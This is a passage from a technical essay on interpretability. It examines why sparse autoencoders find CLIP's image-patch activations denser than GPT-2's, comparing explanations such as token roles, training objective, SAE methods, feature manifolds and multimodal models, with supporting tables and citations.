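CLIP's patches seem to carry a lot of information from elsewhere in the image. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, fed patch vectors from different vision models into a language model and checked whether the patch that most strongly activated a feature for an object, such as a cat, was inside that object's bounding box. With Gemma 2 2B as the language model, the patch was inside the box 93% of the time for DINOv2 but only 20% for CLIP. Fel and colleagues also found features in DINOv2 that fire everywhere in an image except on a particular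 object, so even DINOv2's patches carry some information about the rest of the image.

The available figures for finer patches fit the prediction. Benou and Riklin Raviv's SAE for CLIP ViT-B/16 explained more of the patches' variance with 12 features than the ImageNet TopK SAEs for ViT-B/32 did with 64. But the two groups trained their SAEs differently, and unusually long vectors may inflate the ViT-B/16 result. CLIP ViT-L/14 has even finer patches, but it is also wider and deeper, so comparing it with ViT-B/32 wouldn't isolate the effect of patch size. A fair test would be to train identical TopK SAEs on the patches of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, since both models exist in versions trained on the same data.

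### Token roles

GPT-2 uses each token's final vector to predict the next token, so its loss can fall when late blocks remove features that no longer matter. CLIP's loss uses only the CLS token's final vector, so removing a patch's unneeded features doesn't directly lower the loss.

Joseph and colleagues argue that information moves from the patches to the CLS token. In their ReLU SAEs for the CLS token, the share of alive features rises from 4% at layer 0 to almost 100% at layer 11. In their patch SAEs, the share falls from 100% at layer 7 to 56% at layer 11. But the patch figures are irregular, with 45% at layer 1 and 100% at layer 10, where the sparsity penalty was much heavier. The TopK SAEs give clearer evidence that the CLS token becomes denser as it gathers information. With 64 features active at every layer, explained variance falls from 96% at layers 1 and 2 to 84% at layer 11.

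However, the CLS token has to summarise the whole image and is still sparser than the patches, so having a lot to summarise doesn't explain why the patches are so dense. The gap with GPT-2 is widest after two or three blocks, well before GPT-2 would be likely to discard features that don't affect its prediction. Token roles could therefore explain some of the difference in late layers, but not the early gap.

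### Training objective

CLIP is trained to tell each image's caption apart from many others, so it may keep details that a next-token predictor would discard. *Prisma*'s SAEs for the original DINO let us compare CLIP with a model trained without captions. The table shows ReLU SAEs that cover all tokens.

| Layer | CLIP, L0 | CLIP, explained variance | DINO, L0 | DINO, explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
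| 0 | 1,111 | 99% | 507 | 98% |
| 5 | 1,954 | 98% | 1,001 | 98% |
| 7 | 1,688 | 98% | 1,086 | 98% |
| 9 | 1,534 | 98% | 1,105 | 99% |
| 11 | 1,405 | 98% | 1,085 | 99% |

DINO's SAEs use about half as many features as CLIP's in the early layers and about three quarters as many at the end. Most of these counts again exceed the stream's width, so they are useful mainly for ranking the models. The gap is smaller at layer 8, where both models have SAEs with a heavier sparsity penalty. DINO's SAE explains 90% of the variance there with 530 features. CLIP's would need about 660 to match it, judging by how the error falls across CLIP's published SAEs for that layer. GPT-2's SAE at the same depth explains 92% with 71 features.

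DINO is therefore much closer to CLIP than to GPT-2, so learning from captions can't be the main reason for the gap. The difference between CLIP and DINO may not come from the training objective either. The paper calls the model "DINO-B-32", but DINO's developers released base-size versions only with patches of 16 and 8 pixels. If the label is wrong and the model used smaller patches, that could explain some of DINO's lower L0.

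None of these comparisons separates the effect of the objective from that of the input, because every vision model here differs from GPT-2 in both. CLIP's text encoder and iGPT could help. The text encoder takes text but is trained with CLIP's contrastive objective, while iGPT takes images but predicts the next pixel, much as GPT-2 predicts the next token. If the objective causes the density, CLIP's text tokens should be dense and iGPT's pixels sparse. If the input causes it, the reverse should hold.

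### SAE methods designed for text

Joseph and colleagues used training methods from language research and suggest that methods designed for vision could find sparser codes. Sparser codes are clearly possible, since TopK SAEs for CLIP already need far fewer features than the other SAEs.

An L1 penalty can also inflate L0 through duplicates. An SAE can represent a feature with one dictionary entry at strength 10 or two identical entries at strength 5 each. The reconstruction and the penalty are the same, but the second version doubles L0. Michaud and colleagues trained an L1 SAE on Inception-v1, an older image network that is not a transformer, and found that many of its dictionary directions had a near-duplicate, while few did in Gemma Scope. But Gemma Scope's JumpReLU penalty counts active features, which discourages duplicates, so the difference may have nothing to do with images. Bloom's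 GPT-2 SAEs also have an L1 penalty, so duplicates would widen the gap only if they were more common in CLIP.

Image models don't otherwise seem to require special methods. Olson and colleagues found that SAEs on their class vectors show the same trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as SAEs on language models. The type of SAE made little difference.

Joseph and colleagues thought vision might need a higher $k$, because some features in their SAEs with $k$ of 64 and 128 still responded to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides only weak evidence that 20 features are enough. It trained SAEs with $k=20$ on the CLS token of a larger CLIP model. With the widest dictionaries, the best features had a monosemanticity score of 1.00, compared with 0.50 for the best original neurons. However, the worst SAE features scored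 below the worst neurons, and scores of this kind barely distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones.

Better methods would probably reduce the difference between CLIP and GPT-2 but not eliminate it, since CLIP's patches were still harder to reconstruct when both models had TopK SAEs.

### Smooth properties and straight directions

An SAE works best if features are separate directions that switch on and off. Many visual properties, such as colour, brightness, orientation and distance, vary continuously. In the residual stream, their values may form a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold.

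Some properties, such as hue, have values that form a circle. An SAE can represent any point on the circle exactly using four feature directions, two for each axis, with at most two features active at once. It can also divide the circle into short arcs and assign one feature to each, so that only one is active at a time. The average error then depends on the number of arcs.

| Dictionary entries for the circle | Active features | Unexplained share |
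|---|---|---|
| 4, used in pairs | 2 | 0% |
| 4 tiles | 1 | 18% |
| 8 tiles | 1 | 5% |
| 24 tiles | 1 | 0.6% |

A manifold can therefore be represented with a low L0, but this takes many dictionary entries. The number of tiles needed for the same accuracy grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension. A dictionary too small to hold them all has to use about one active feature per dimension. A patch with 20 such properties, each spanning three dimensions, would then have an L0 of about 60 instead of 20. This could triple CLIP's L0, but explaining a 15-fold gap would require properties with many more dimensions.

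Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds to see how the SAEs divide up each shape. On hollow circles and spheres, the SAEs kept improving as they used more entries to cover the shape. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength varied, the improvement stopped at about two entries per dimension. The researchers consider this second case more realistic.

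If an SAE can lower its loss by tiling manifolds with many entries, a few common manifolds could take up most of its dictionary. In one simulation with a single manifold and many ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million entries learned only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues model the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature as proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss remaining on a feature after it is given $n$ entries as $n^{-\beta}$. In this model, common manifolds take up most of the dictionary when $\beta < \alpha$. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05.

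The paper estimates $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from the frequency slopes in Gemma Scope, which would suggest a problem. But in its formula the slope is $1+\alpha$, so slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 would make $\alpha$ negative, outside the range the model covers. The paper leaves open whether real SAEs have this problem.

Language models have manifolds too. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved structures for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the model's activations from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed its predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use these structures. They then trained five types of SAE with sparsity settings of 64 to 256. All five types spread each manifold over more features than it has dimensions. On the manifold for years, some features responded to the year's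 last digit and others to the decade.

In synthetic tests, SAEs that could use many active features were the most prone to having several redundant features fire for the same point. Joseph and colleagues' CLIP SAEs, trained with a light sparsity penalty, may have the same problem. If so, part of the difference attributed to geometry comes from how the SAEs were trained.

Manifolds could still matter more in images, because they would be active more often. Nearly every patch has a colour, a brightness and an orientation, while few words refer to years or temperatures. To test this, researchers would have to count how many manifolds are active on an average token in each kind of model.

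### Mixtures of landmarks

Fel and colleagues' idea that each DINOv2 token is a sum of mixtures of landmarks is a more specific geometric account. They call it the Minkowski representation hypothesis and base it on how attention works. Each attention head gives a token a weighted average of vectors computed from the other tokens, with weights that are positive and add up to 1. The head's output therefore lies somewhere between those vectors. With $H$ heads, the total is

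$$y = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i \alpha_{h,i}\,u_{h,i}, \qquad \alpha_{h,i}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i \alpha_{h,i}=1,$$

where $u_{h,i}$ is what head $h$ would add to the stream if it attended only to token $i$. The possible outputs of each head form a solid shape with flat sides, and adding one point from each shape gives what mathematicians call their Minkowski sum. A concept would then be a landmark or a region within these shapes, rather than a direction.

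This could make a vision model's activations appear dense when decomposed by an SAE, since each mixture may take several features to approximate. But GPT-2 small and CLIP's image encoder both have twelve heads per layer, and the same formula applies to both. The hypothesis would explain the gap only if vision models blend more landmarks at once, perhaps because their heads spread attention over more tokens.

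The mathematics also doesn't fully establish the hypothesis. The vectors $u_{h,i}$ change with every input, so the formula doesn't show that different images share the same landmarks. The formula leaves out what the MLPs add.

Fel and colleagues present suggestive evidence for their proposed geometry. Straight lines between two patch vectors quickly leave the region where real ones lie, but paths through neighbouring patch vectors stay close to it. The landmark test is also consistent with the proposal, though it used separate landmarks for each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. They call the evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same results.

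They also suggest that DINOv2's training encourages mixtures, because it compares images using two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes. CLIP has no such prototypes, so this can't explain why its patches are dense.

### Image and text tokens in one model

Many systems that answer questions about images turn patch vectors into extra tokens for a language model. The image and text tokens then pass through the same layers, which removes most differences in architecture, width and depth.

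In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a CLIP image encoder to Gemma 2 2B and trained only the linear map between them. Because the language model did not change, they could apply the existing Gemma Scope SAEs to both image and text tokens. In the early layers, image tokens had more active features than text tokens and a larger reconstruction error. The two kinds of token became similar around layer 18 of 26.

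These SAEs were trained only on text, and unfamiliar input can raise L0 by itself, as shuffled words did in Pythia-160M. This result therefore does not confirm that images are denser.

Image and text embeddings may also represent the same concepts with different directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate SAEs on the image and text embeddings of four models in the CLIP family. For each of 65 object categories, they paired the image feature and the text feature that best detected it. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. Independently trained SAEs for the same kind of input agreed more closely, so random variation in training can't account for all of the difference.

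At that angle, the text direction captures about a quarter of the image direction's squared length. A text SAE would need several other features to approximate the rest, so its L0 would rise even if the image contained no more concepts than the text. Lee and colleagues studied CLIP's final embeddings rather than the residual stream of a language model, but a similar mismatch could explain some of Venhoff and colleagues' result.

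Kravets and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, image tokens again became as sparse as text tokens only in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they stayed dense and poorly reconstructed at every layer. The late convergence that Venhoff and colleagues found therefore does not occur in every language model.

They then trained the linear map with an added penalty for image tokens that the text SAE reconstructed poorly. Image tokens became about as sparse as text tokens from the first layer onward, in both Llama and Gemma. Gemma 2 2B scored slightly lower on standard tests of image understanding, while Llama improved on most of them.

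This is the strongest evidence that image information doesn't have to be dense. But the new penalty also favors a map that discards whatever the text SAE can't represent, so the tokens may be sparser partly because they carry less of the image. The tests might not reveal a loss of fine texture or exact shade, because they mostly involve questions about objects and scenes.

A fairer comparison would use SAEs trained on both image and text tokens. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on 1.5 billion image and text tokens at five layers of a multimodal model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features, so a difference between images and text would appear only in the reconstruction error.

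Researchers would need to compare image tokens and text tokens at equal explained variance, with enough dictionary entries for each. If the image tokens still needed more features, the cause would have to be the images or the vision encoder that processed them first.
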